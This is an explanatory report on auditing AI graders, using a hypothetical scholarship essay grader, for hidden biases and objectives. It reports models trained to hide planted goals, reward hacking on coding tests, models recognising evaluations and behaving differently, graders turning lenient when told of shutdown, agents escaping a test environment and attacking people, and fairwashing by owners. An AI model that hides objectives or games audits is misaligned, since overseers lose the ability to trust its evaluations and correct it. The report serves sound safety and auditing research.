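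The evidence was a small part of the training data, the documents about reward-model errors. A team that found them could read the list of errors or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed. It had no access to the training data or, according to United Nations University, to the model's internal workings.

Ordinary conversation revealed plenty of odd habits but not their cause. When asked about chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour. An auditor who has only the scholarship grader's marks could similarly end up with a list of confirmed biases and no way to tell what connects them.

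Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model may not have a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it. The losing team also lacked two kinds of access, so its failure does not show which of them it needed. The replication supports the view that sending a model messages is, by itself, a weak way to find a hidden objective. Two indirect ways of prompting had elicited information about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, and both essentially failed on the new one. One pattern of internal activity appeared whenever the new model exploited an error, but the researchers ran no audit game, so they do not know whether it would have helped anyone find the objective.

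### Auditors that are language models

A language model can play the game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human teams know the answer after playing once. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model under investigation, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the answer in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents side by side and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so both rates may be too favourable.

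A single game cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only in particular circumstances. The researchers trained all the models not to confess.

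An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how this rate changed with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
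| The model continues documents that a second model has started | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of conversations that a second model has set up | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers whose opening words a second model has chosen | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all relied on a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs with these tools, no better than with chat. One reason is that the agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never used document completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model.

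Tools for examining the model's internals worked less well. On one group of easier models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. The agent sometimes had evidence it could not interpret. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the expected tests. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave the agent false leads. For example, the adjustment for honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

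Models that had learned a planted behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, perhaps because the documents had also taught them a description they could inadvertently reveal. Both kinds were harder to audit when they had been trained more effectively not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

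The success rates are generous in that they count a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones as a success. Someone auditing a real grader would have to test all ten. For 5-point bonuses on the scholarship grader, with a correction for ten tests, this would take about 20 pairs of essays per guess, or 200 in total. Testing a short list takes little work compared with producing one that includes the right answer.

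### What carries over to a grader that returns only numbers

The most successful tools in AuditBench need a model that can answer an interviewer, continue a document or write a user's message. They do not work on a grader that returns only numbers, unless it is a general-purpose model whose operator is willing to change its instructions. An outside auditor usually can't change them.

BiasScope has the same problem, because its teacher works from the grader's explanations. These may matter less than the design suggests. When the researchers kept the grader's first explanation but left out the follow-up ones, the number of accepted biases fell only from 27 to 25 for one grader and from 48 to 43 for another. A version for the scholarship grader would have to work without any explanations, using only the surprising marks.

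Auditors can also vary the inputs to a model that gives only scores. A second model can write thousands of essays for the scholarship grader as easily as it can write prompts for a chatbot, and the search by Wang and colleagues needed only the reward model's scores. But the auditor loses the clues that a written reply can contain. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the model had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. If the scholarship grader favoured the children of the company's staff, its marks would not include the company's name. Somebody would have to think of the company, or a varied set of essays would have to mention it by luck.

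When a model grades with numbers, an auditor can rank any quantity of inputs by score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used this to avoid guessing which words to test. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top and "blacks" near the bottom, close to "killers" and "massacres". More generally, the models undervalued references to certain groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people.

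Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. If the hateful texts in the training data often name these groups, a model could learn to give low scores to the names themselves. A scholarship grader that had learned this might take points off an essay about the writer's own community. The auditor would still have to test this with whole essays, because a model may score them differently from one-word answers to odd questions. Nobody can try every possible essay, but an auditor could take a single sentence, such as "I grew up in a ___ family", try every word that fits and use the extreme scores to list possible biases to test.

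The reasoning behind the audit game also applies here, although its interviews do not. Suppose a search confirms that the scholarship grader rewards praise of the company and marks down its critics. The auditor can then write down the prediction described earlier, that a grader promoting the company will also favour essays that praise its partners, and test it on new essays. A prediction made in advance needs no correction for the 200 features in the original search, so detecting a 2-point effect takes 71 pairs instead of 182. Several correct predictions about unrelated kinds of essay would be evidence of an objective, for the same reason that the five held-back errors were.

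### Planted and natural behaviour

Success rates from audit games are for planted behaviours, which may differ from those that arise by accident. Planted behaviours could be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that developed over the whole of training may be more diffuse. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find, because the researchers trained these models not to reveal them, whereas a grader that learned a bias against dialect from old marks would not have been trained to hide it.

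AuditBench deals with this partly by varying how it plants behaviours. Since nobody knows which method best resembles a natural fault, it recommends testing any tool on several kinds of model. The wide range in its results supports this, because a tool tested only on the easiest group could look excellent and be useless on the hardest.

Searches have also found behaviours that nobody planted, such as the preference for extra spaces. Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model and leaves people to review the results. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and it also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency that Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

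These discoveries don't show how much a search misses, because nobody has a complete list of a model's natural biases. Researchers can measure misses by planting biases, since they know which ones they planted. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases through its instructions, their method detected 85% of them. All six misses came from checking whether the model had mentioned the bias in its reasoning, a step that a search on a grader without explanations would not need. Wang and colleagues planted preferences for three simple features, such as bulleted lists. Their search could suggest the right feature even when the effect was faint, but it worked best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not. It would probably find a bias about a dialect that 10% of applicants use before one about praise that appears in 1 essay in 1,000.

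An auditor can make a rough estimate of what a search has missed by running a second one independently, as ecologists do when they count animals by catching them twice. If one search finds 20 natural biases, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the second search has found half of what the first did. If it finds half of everything, there are about 30 biases in all:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two searches together have found 25 biases, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that every bias is equally easy to find and that the two searches miss biases independently. Searches that use similar language models to suggest features will tend to miss the same biases, in which case the true number could be much higher.

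## When a grader or its owner can recognise an audit

Every test described so far relies on the grader treating the auditor's essays like everyone else's. That condition can fail in three ways. The model may recognise a test and grade differently. The foundation may give the auditor altered or selected evidence, or it may change the model after the audit, so that an accurate report describes a grader no longer in use.

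### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports an early sign from Claude 3 Opus, which remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to test its attention.

Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognise a test by showing it records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which are which. Needham and colleagues used 1,000 records from 61 sources. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of models acting as agents.

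Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested, without being prompted to. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

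The 96% figure does not show that the model can tell tests from ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would easily reach 96% too. The figure needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real use, and found similar rates except in a test that tried to talk the model out of its rules. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

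Anthropic has looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in its models' internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this activity linked that awareness to a concrete choice, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

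### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong objective shifted the rate in the opposite direction.

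*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative. They may be consistent with OpenAI's results, because the line hints at what the benchmark measures as well as saying that the task is a test.

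When auditing the scholarship grader, the greater danger may therefore be revealing what the audit is testing. A grader that sees the same essay in two dialects side by side can easily infer that the auditor is checking for dialect bias. If the auditor sends each version as a separate request, the grader sees only an ordinary essay. A grading audit can be much harder to recognise than a test of an agent, which needs an invented situation with files, tools and something tempting to do.

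### Graders told what their verdicts will do

The closest evidence about graders comes from Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*. They had three models judge 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, first with no mention of consequences. They then had the models judge the same answers again with one of three notices: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

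The table shows the results for borderline answers, which were subtly harmful or misleading. A negative number means the grader called fewer answers unsafe after reading the notice.

| Grader and question set | Called unsafe, no notice | Retraining (points) | Shutdown (points) | Release (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
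| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

All three graders became more lenient on the first set of questions, but results on the second set were mixed. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.6 to 3.0 points towards leniency over both sets and all kinds of answers, but their detailed results average only 1.2 to 2.2 points. On a third set, of everyday questions, the graders became stricter towards answers that refused to help.

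This experiment changes the consequences of a grade, which is the test proposed earlier for telling an objective from a bias. A grader with the objective of protecting the models it graded would be lenient after all three notices, as these graders mostly were. It should also be most lenient when a low score meant permanent shutdown, but on average these graders were not. The experiment also had no placebo, such as an equally prominent notice with nothing at stake, so the graders may have been reacting to any notice marked as important.

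The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the notices and found none in 4,560 judgements, which they take as proof that the influence leaves no trace. But the search may have failed. Its terms included "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

The experiment shows that a sentence about the stakes can change a grader's verdicts. It does not show that graders recognise audits and grade differently as a result, because the researchers never compared a grader that believed it was being audited with one that believed it was marking real work.

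### A grader that writes no reasoning

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming in tests comes from the models' written reasoning. A grader that returns only a number provides no such reasoning, so an auditor cannot count how often it suspects a test.

A model that writes out no reasoning may still be able to recognise an audit. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Noticing that an essay looks artificial probably takes much less computation. A small reward model trained only to score answers is less likely to recognise an audit, though the lack of an explanation does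 not rule it out.

An auditor can still measure whether signs of an audit change the marks. If the foundation allows changes to the grader's instructions, the auditor can have the grader mark the dialect and placebo versions of each essay twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an added line saying that this is an audit for dialect bias. If the line removes the 2-point deduction, the auditor would need about 134 essays, or 536 gradings, for an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the same amounts of random error as before. Finding no change would be weaker evidence, since the grader might have recognised the audit without the line.

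A clean result is less reassuring if the grader or its owner could have recognised the audit. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a grader deducts points for dialect, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the deduction and a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a clean result, the auditor's estimate should fall to 5%. If a biased grader would have a 30% chance of recognising the test and marking fairly until it ended, the estimate should fall only to about 10%.

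A bad audit result keeps most of its value as evidence even if the grader recognised the audit. UK AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, often reasoning on invalid grounds that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Likewise, if the scholarship grader deducts points for dialect in an audit, the foundation should not dismiss the finding because the essays looked artificial.

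Sometimes a model recognises tests so often that a clean result has little value. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Fairwashing and how auditors detect it

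A grader's owner can also mislead an auditor, even if the model does not detect the audit. Fairwashing means manipulating the evidence in an audit so that an unfair system looks fair. Goyal and colleagues study one form of it, in which a developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They measure how much easier this is to expose with access to the model's internals. Auditors without such access can compare the evidence with information the owner does not control.

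Applicants know their own marks, so they are one independent source for checking the foundation's records. Suppose the records leave out the 66 or so applicants who write in the dialect and failed only because of the deduction. An auditor who collects marks directly from randomly chosen applicants needs 453 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one who is missing from the records. Approaching only applicants who write in the dialect, perhaps through their schools, reduces that number to 44. One missing applicant would not prove that the omission was deliberate, but the foundation would have to explain it. The auditor can also check that the number of passes in the records matches the number of scholarships awarded.

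Records from live use are more trustworthy if the auditor chooses them. The foundation could deposit each year's essays and marks with a third party when it issues the marks, before anyone knows which ones an auditor will request. Marks issued before the decision to hold an audit are especially useful, because neither the grader nor its owner could have adjusted them for the audit.

Hidden repeat queries test whether the auditor and the applicants are using the same grader. The auditor has an essay graded through the audit channel, then submits it again as an ordinary application. If the deduction appears only in the second channel, about 71 dialect essays give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same number of pairs as in the original dialect test. The foundation's trustees or a regulator would need to authorise the submissions and withdraw them before anyone awarded money. The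 two channels might also differ for innocent reasons, such as old instructions left in the audit copy, but that would still invalidate the audit.

An owner can limit what outside investigators examine and report. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, theirs was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Such terms do not imply that the evidence was false, but an audit report should list them so that readers know what the investigators could not ask.

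### Changes after the audit

Even when a foundation is honest and its grader does not recognise the audit, updating the model can make the audit obsolete. The racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured reversed between model versions. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that a model's response to being tested can also change.

The simplest precaution is a version check. The audit report should record the exact version of the model, its instructions, the marking scale and the settings of the software that turns probabilities into a mark. If the foundation runs the model on its own computers, it can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model's files that almost certainly changes if any part of those files changes. A foundation that rents a model usually has only the provider's version name, and the provider could change something without changing the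 name.

Grading a fixed set of essays repeatedly can reveal changes in the grader that its version name does not show. The auditor has the grader mark each essay many times during the audit, say 16, to establish a baseline, and then mark the same essays again at intervals. In the scholarship example, 42 essays give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change in overall severity, if the size of the change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 2 points. In Sunkavalli's audit, as few as 20 essays were enough to detect most of the version changes, which were much larger.

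The dialect deduction can change while the average stays stable, because so few applicants write in the dialect. The fixed set should therefore include counterfactual pairs, with about 75 needed to detect a new 2-point deduction. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* could reduce the number of queries some repeat audits need, but in its professions test the estimates were much less reliable during the first 100 to 120 queries, so it offers little help with a very quick check.

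Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would raise between two and three a year even if nothing changed. Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce that to about one every 19 years, but the foundation would need roughly twice as many essays.

The fixed essays must stay private, because a later model trained on them could mark them fairly and still penalise the same dialect elsewhere. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models which learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test. Adding a few new pairs of essays at each check would help to expose such a model, since it would mark down the dialect in the new essays but not in the old ones.

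### Conditions for trusting a behavioural evaluation

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could perform a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. He sorts evaluations into four kinds, each relying on a different assumption.

| Kind of evaluation | Assumption | Possible use on the scholarship grader |
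|---|---|---|
| Test the model without further training | The model does not game the evaluation | Find out whether it deducts points for dialect |
| Train the model by rewarding success at the task, then test it | No exploration hacking: the model does not avoid the successful behaviour so that training never rewards it | Find out whether it can identify the company's partners, using only a way to check its answers |
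| Train the model on examples of the task, then test it on similar ones | No gradient hacking: the model does not influence how training changes it | The same, using essays already labelled by partner |
| Assess how well people understand the model's workings | Hubinger leaves this open | Find out what produces the deduction |

Most grading audits belong in the first row. According to Hubinger, an auditor can trust one only with a reason to believe that the model is not gaming the test, and more tests of the same kind cannot provide that reason. A grader that games one audit could game the others too.

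The training-based evaluations are more reliable, particularly the one that uses examples, since Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult for models that are not well beyond human ability. But they show only what a grader can do. They could help to rule out a suspected objective. For example, if a copy of the scholarship grader still cannot identify the company's partners after training on labelled essays, the original is probably not favouring those partners deliberately. The evaluations cannot show whether the grader deducts points for dialect by default, because the training would change the grader.

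Hubinger also argues that an advanced model will be better at spotting tests than people are at disguising them. It can treat everything as a test until it sees something an auditor could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. This is a serious problem for tests of rare and catastrophic actions, since a model could wait years for the right moment, but it is less serious for grading. A grader that behaved fairly until it saw such proof would treat nearly every applicant fairly, because scholarship essays do not contain it.

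An auditor can also avoid disguise by using marks from live use, which are the behaviour in question. But the auditor then depends on the owner for honest records and loses the control that counterfactual pairs provide. Submitting the pairs unannounced among real applications restores that control. The grader has little to recognise if the edits read naturally. The owner does not know which essays to treat differently. This design comes closest to meeting Hubinger's first condition, and it does not rely on the grader's good behaviour in earlier tests.

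## What access to internals, training data and computing power adds

An auditor can slip counterfactual pairs in among real applications without access to the grader's internal workings. But Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are not rigorous enough, and two of their reasons apply directly to grading. A developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, and a finite number of queries can show that a bias exists but cannot rule one out.

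White-box access can supply some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Similarly, if the scholarship grader's internal activity does not distinguish the company's business partners from other firms, the grader is probably not favouring them. But the information may be present and the classifier too weak to find it.

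White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change to each internal value would affect the grade. An auditor can use them to search for wording that raises the grade, instead of trying words at random. This works less well for text than for images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Auditors without white-box access can sometimes develop attacks on open models and then use them on closed ones, as researchers did with several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

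These are arguments about what access makes possible. More recent experiments have measured how much it adds.

### Shifting a concept and watching the grade

As a language model reads an essay, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. To find the direction for a dialect, an auditor can run the grader on essays in the dialect and in standard English, average the lists for each group, and subtract the standard English average from the dialect average. Adding some of this difference to the lists for a new essay, a technique called steering, should make the network treat the essay as if it were in the dialect, even though its words haven't changed.

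Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into an audit. Their way of finding the direction gives more weight to texts that the model itself links strongly to one end of the concept. Before steering, they remove whatever amount of the concept the activity already contains. For a small example, suppose a layer has only two numbers and the dialect direction is (0.6, 0.8). An essay's activity is (3, 1), measured from the average for neutral texts. The amount of dialect in it is

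0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along the dialect direction. The auditor then adds the direction back at a chosen strength, from −1 for clearly standard English to +1 for clearly dialect, and runs the rest of the network to get the grade. If the average grade falls steadily from 61 at −1 to 59 at +1, the slope is −1 point per unit, and the deduction over the whole range is 2 points.

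Cyberey and colleagues tested open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, university admissions and medical diagnosis. On admissions and diagnosis, most models showed gaps of less than 1 percentage point whether the researchers steered them or edited the input, so steering does not always show bias. On credit, the two methods often disagreed. The table shows the gap between women and men in the predicted chance of being a bad credit risk, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated women as the lower risk.

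| Model | Sex stated in the application | Steering, per unit | Most strongly male or female names | Names at least 60% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 | −0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 | −0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 | −0.59 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 | −0.23 |

Llama 3.1 looked almost neutral when the application stated the applicant's sex, but steering and strongly gendered names both revealed a clear preference for women. For Fin-Llama3, stating the sex even indicated a bias in the wrong direction. Steering therefore revealed a real bias that stating the sex had missed, though it added no information for Qwen2.5.

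The steering figures, however, are on a different scale from the others. They give the change per unit, and the full range from male to female is two units, so Llama 3.1's total shift is about 10 points. That is more than twice the effect of the most gendered names and about 19 times the effect of the wider set. Steering is a good way to learn which concepts a grader responds to, but it can push a concept further than real applications do, so an auditor still needs realistic pairs to measure how much those concepts affect applicants.

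The court task is the closest to the dialect deduction. The only evidence was a statement by the defendant, in either African American English or the standard English of most White Americans. Changing the dialect raised the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a legal model, by 2.9 points. Steering raised it by 19.7 points per unit with a direction built from dialect texts, but by only 4.6 with one built from a different collection. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 14.7 points in Saul-7B's case. Yet steering the models towards the Black end of the direction raised convictions. An auditor who tested only stated race would therefore have reported the opposite bias from one who used steering.

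Cyberey and colleagues checked in two ways that steering changed only the intended concept. They correlated how far each first name moved the model's activity along the gender direction with the percentage of people with that name who are female. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, so the direction tracks gender. They then calculated the share of the variation in credit predictions explained by each other fact about the applicant, such as credit history or length of employment. For the five most important facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while stating the applicant's sex changed them by up to 0.02 and adding a name by up to 0.07.

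By this measure, steering isolates gender better than editing the text does. But the check covers only facts listed in the application. The gender direction came from sentences describing stereotyped traits, so steering might also change how warm or assertive the applicant seems. The method also assumes that a single direction can represent the concept, which is not true of every concept.

### Inside a biased judgement

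In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied steering to graders. They made favourable and unfavourable versions of answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, for each of seven biases. For example, they added a note about what earlier reviewers had thought, named a more or less capable model as the author, or changed the tone. Seven models scored the versions from 1 to 10. The unfavourable versions lowered every model's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while the favourable ones made much less difference. Llama 3.1 8B took off 1.56 points when a note said that most reviewers disliked the answer, but it also took off 0.46 when the note said that most liked it.

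People who compared answers with and without such notes rated them as equally good, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models marked answers down unfairly. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters could see that the two answers were otherwise the same, whereas the models scored one version at a time. A person who saw only the version with bad reviews might have marked it down too.

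The researchers examined the internal activity of three of the seven models, all of them open. For each bias, they selected answers whose scores had moved by at least 2 points after an edit and compared the activity for the original and edited versions. Most of the change lay along three to five directions, which differed between biases and became clearer in later layers. Adding the main direction to the activity for an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activity for an edited answer brought the score close to the original.

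Several controls tested whether steering did more than disturb the model in a general way. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of the correct one, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. At least 93% of the steered outputs also had to be valid scores, and steering had to preserve the ranking of the answers at least as well as a comparable edit to the text.

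The swap shows that the directions are only partly specific to each bias. The shared part could be a general tendency to mark answers down. That would not be surprising, because the researchers had chosen answers whose scores had changed. Xu and colleagues claim only that shifting activity along a bias's direction is enough to produce that bias. The grader may normally produce biased scores in some other way.

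The directions also helped predict unfair scores. The researchers tested a simple formula on three benchmarks not used to find the directions. Given two answers, only one of which would lose at least a point, the formula identified that answer 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A more complicated predictor did better on familiar benchmarks but was right only 75% of the time on the new ones. A foundation could use such a formula to send doubtful cases to a human marker, but it would have to build one for its own grader and for biases it already knew about.

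### What can stand in for access

Owners often refuse the access that steering requires, so it matters whether an auditor can get equally good results without it. Goyal and colleagues tested many combinations of access, queries and computing power, which let them see when more of one made up for less of another. Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the audit, and they measured computing power by the probe's size.

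The probe had three tasks: to estimate a fairness gap between two groups, to detect manipulated responses (fairwashing) using responses to other inputs, and to recognise lies. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data, so those results may not carry over to language models. The third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

For manipulation and lies, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

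| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting manipulated responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with the most data | One layer adds 0.13 on average |

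A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. The scholarship grader's dialect deduction is similar. An auditor who can submit 71 pairs and see the marks would gain little from access to the model's internals.

Manipulated responses are different because a verdict alone doesn't show which input produced it. In the experiment, a simulated developer handed over the model's response to the most similar input that got the opposite verdict with about the same confidence. A probe that saw only the verdict did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the verdict helped, and so did access to two of the three hidden layers, including the one closest to the input, which probably retains details that later layers lose. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking activity in several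 layers is harder than changing a verdict, but their simulated developer didn't try to fake any and handed over real activity from the wrong input.

For lies, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A probe with that layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. An owner could therefore give the auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing one layer. With Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra examples could make up for missing layers.

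The probe scored this high only when tested on the kind of lie it had learned from, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More examples often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe was learning traces of the instruction to deceive.

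An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a grader would have the same problem, because there are no labelled examples of that objective to train a probe on. Internal tools also had mixed results in AuditBench. Whether black-box access is enough therefore depends on the question. It can be enough to measure a gap the auditor has already specified, but not to check whether the owner's answers are genuine, unless the auditor has an independent source such as the applicants' own marks.

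### What the training data can reveal

Training data, unlike grades, can show where a bias came from. Suppose the scholarship grader learned from 50,000 essays marked by people, 5,000 of them in the dialect. If the dialect essays average 2 points less than the others, the auditor can measure that gap to within about 0.35 points without submitting anything to the grader. The gap may reflect the quality of the essays, so the auditor would also need fresh marks on a sample, preferably from people who know the dialect. If the fresh marks showed that the original markers were unfair, the foundation would know that retraining on the original marks would bring the deduction back.

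Rare features are also easier to find in the training data. If 1 in 1,000 of the essays praises the company, a text search for its name would quickly find all 50 or so, which is enough to show clearly that their marks average 5 points above the rest. The auditor still has to think of searching for companies, but a list of who supplied the essays might suggest it.

An auditor can also get ideas for tests from records of how the developer built the model. Casper and colleagues point out that if an unrepresentative group produced the training data, the model may have absorbed that group's biases. From the developer's own test results, an auditor can learn what is left to check. Those results can also show whether the developer knew about the dialect deduction before the grader's launch, which no test of the grader could establish.

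Training data cannot show what the model learned from it. A grading model might ignore a pattern in its training essays or extend it to cases the essays never covered. Evidence of a natural bias may also be spread thinly over millions of texts, unlike evidence of the behaviour planted in the 2025 audit game. A foundation that rents a general-purpose model probably has none of the model's training data to share.

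If the foundation adapted an open model, an auditor can compare the grader with the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity when it fires. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had introduced. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Retraining the grader to drop the dialect deduction could also hide the deduction instead of removing it, so the foundation should check for it in kinds of essay that the retraining did not use.

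### Translating activity into text

Steering and probes require an auditor to choose a concept in advance. Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language, so they could suggest a cause nobody had thought of, even for a grader that gives no explanation.

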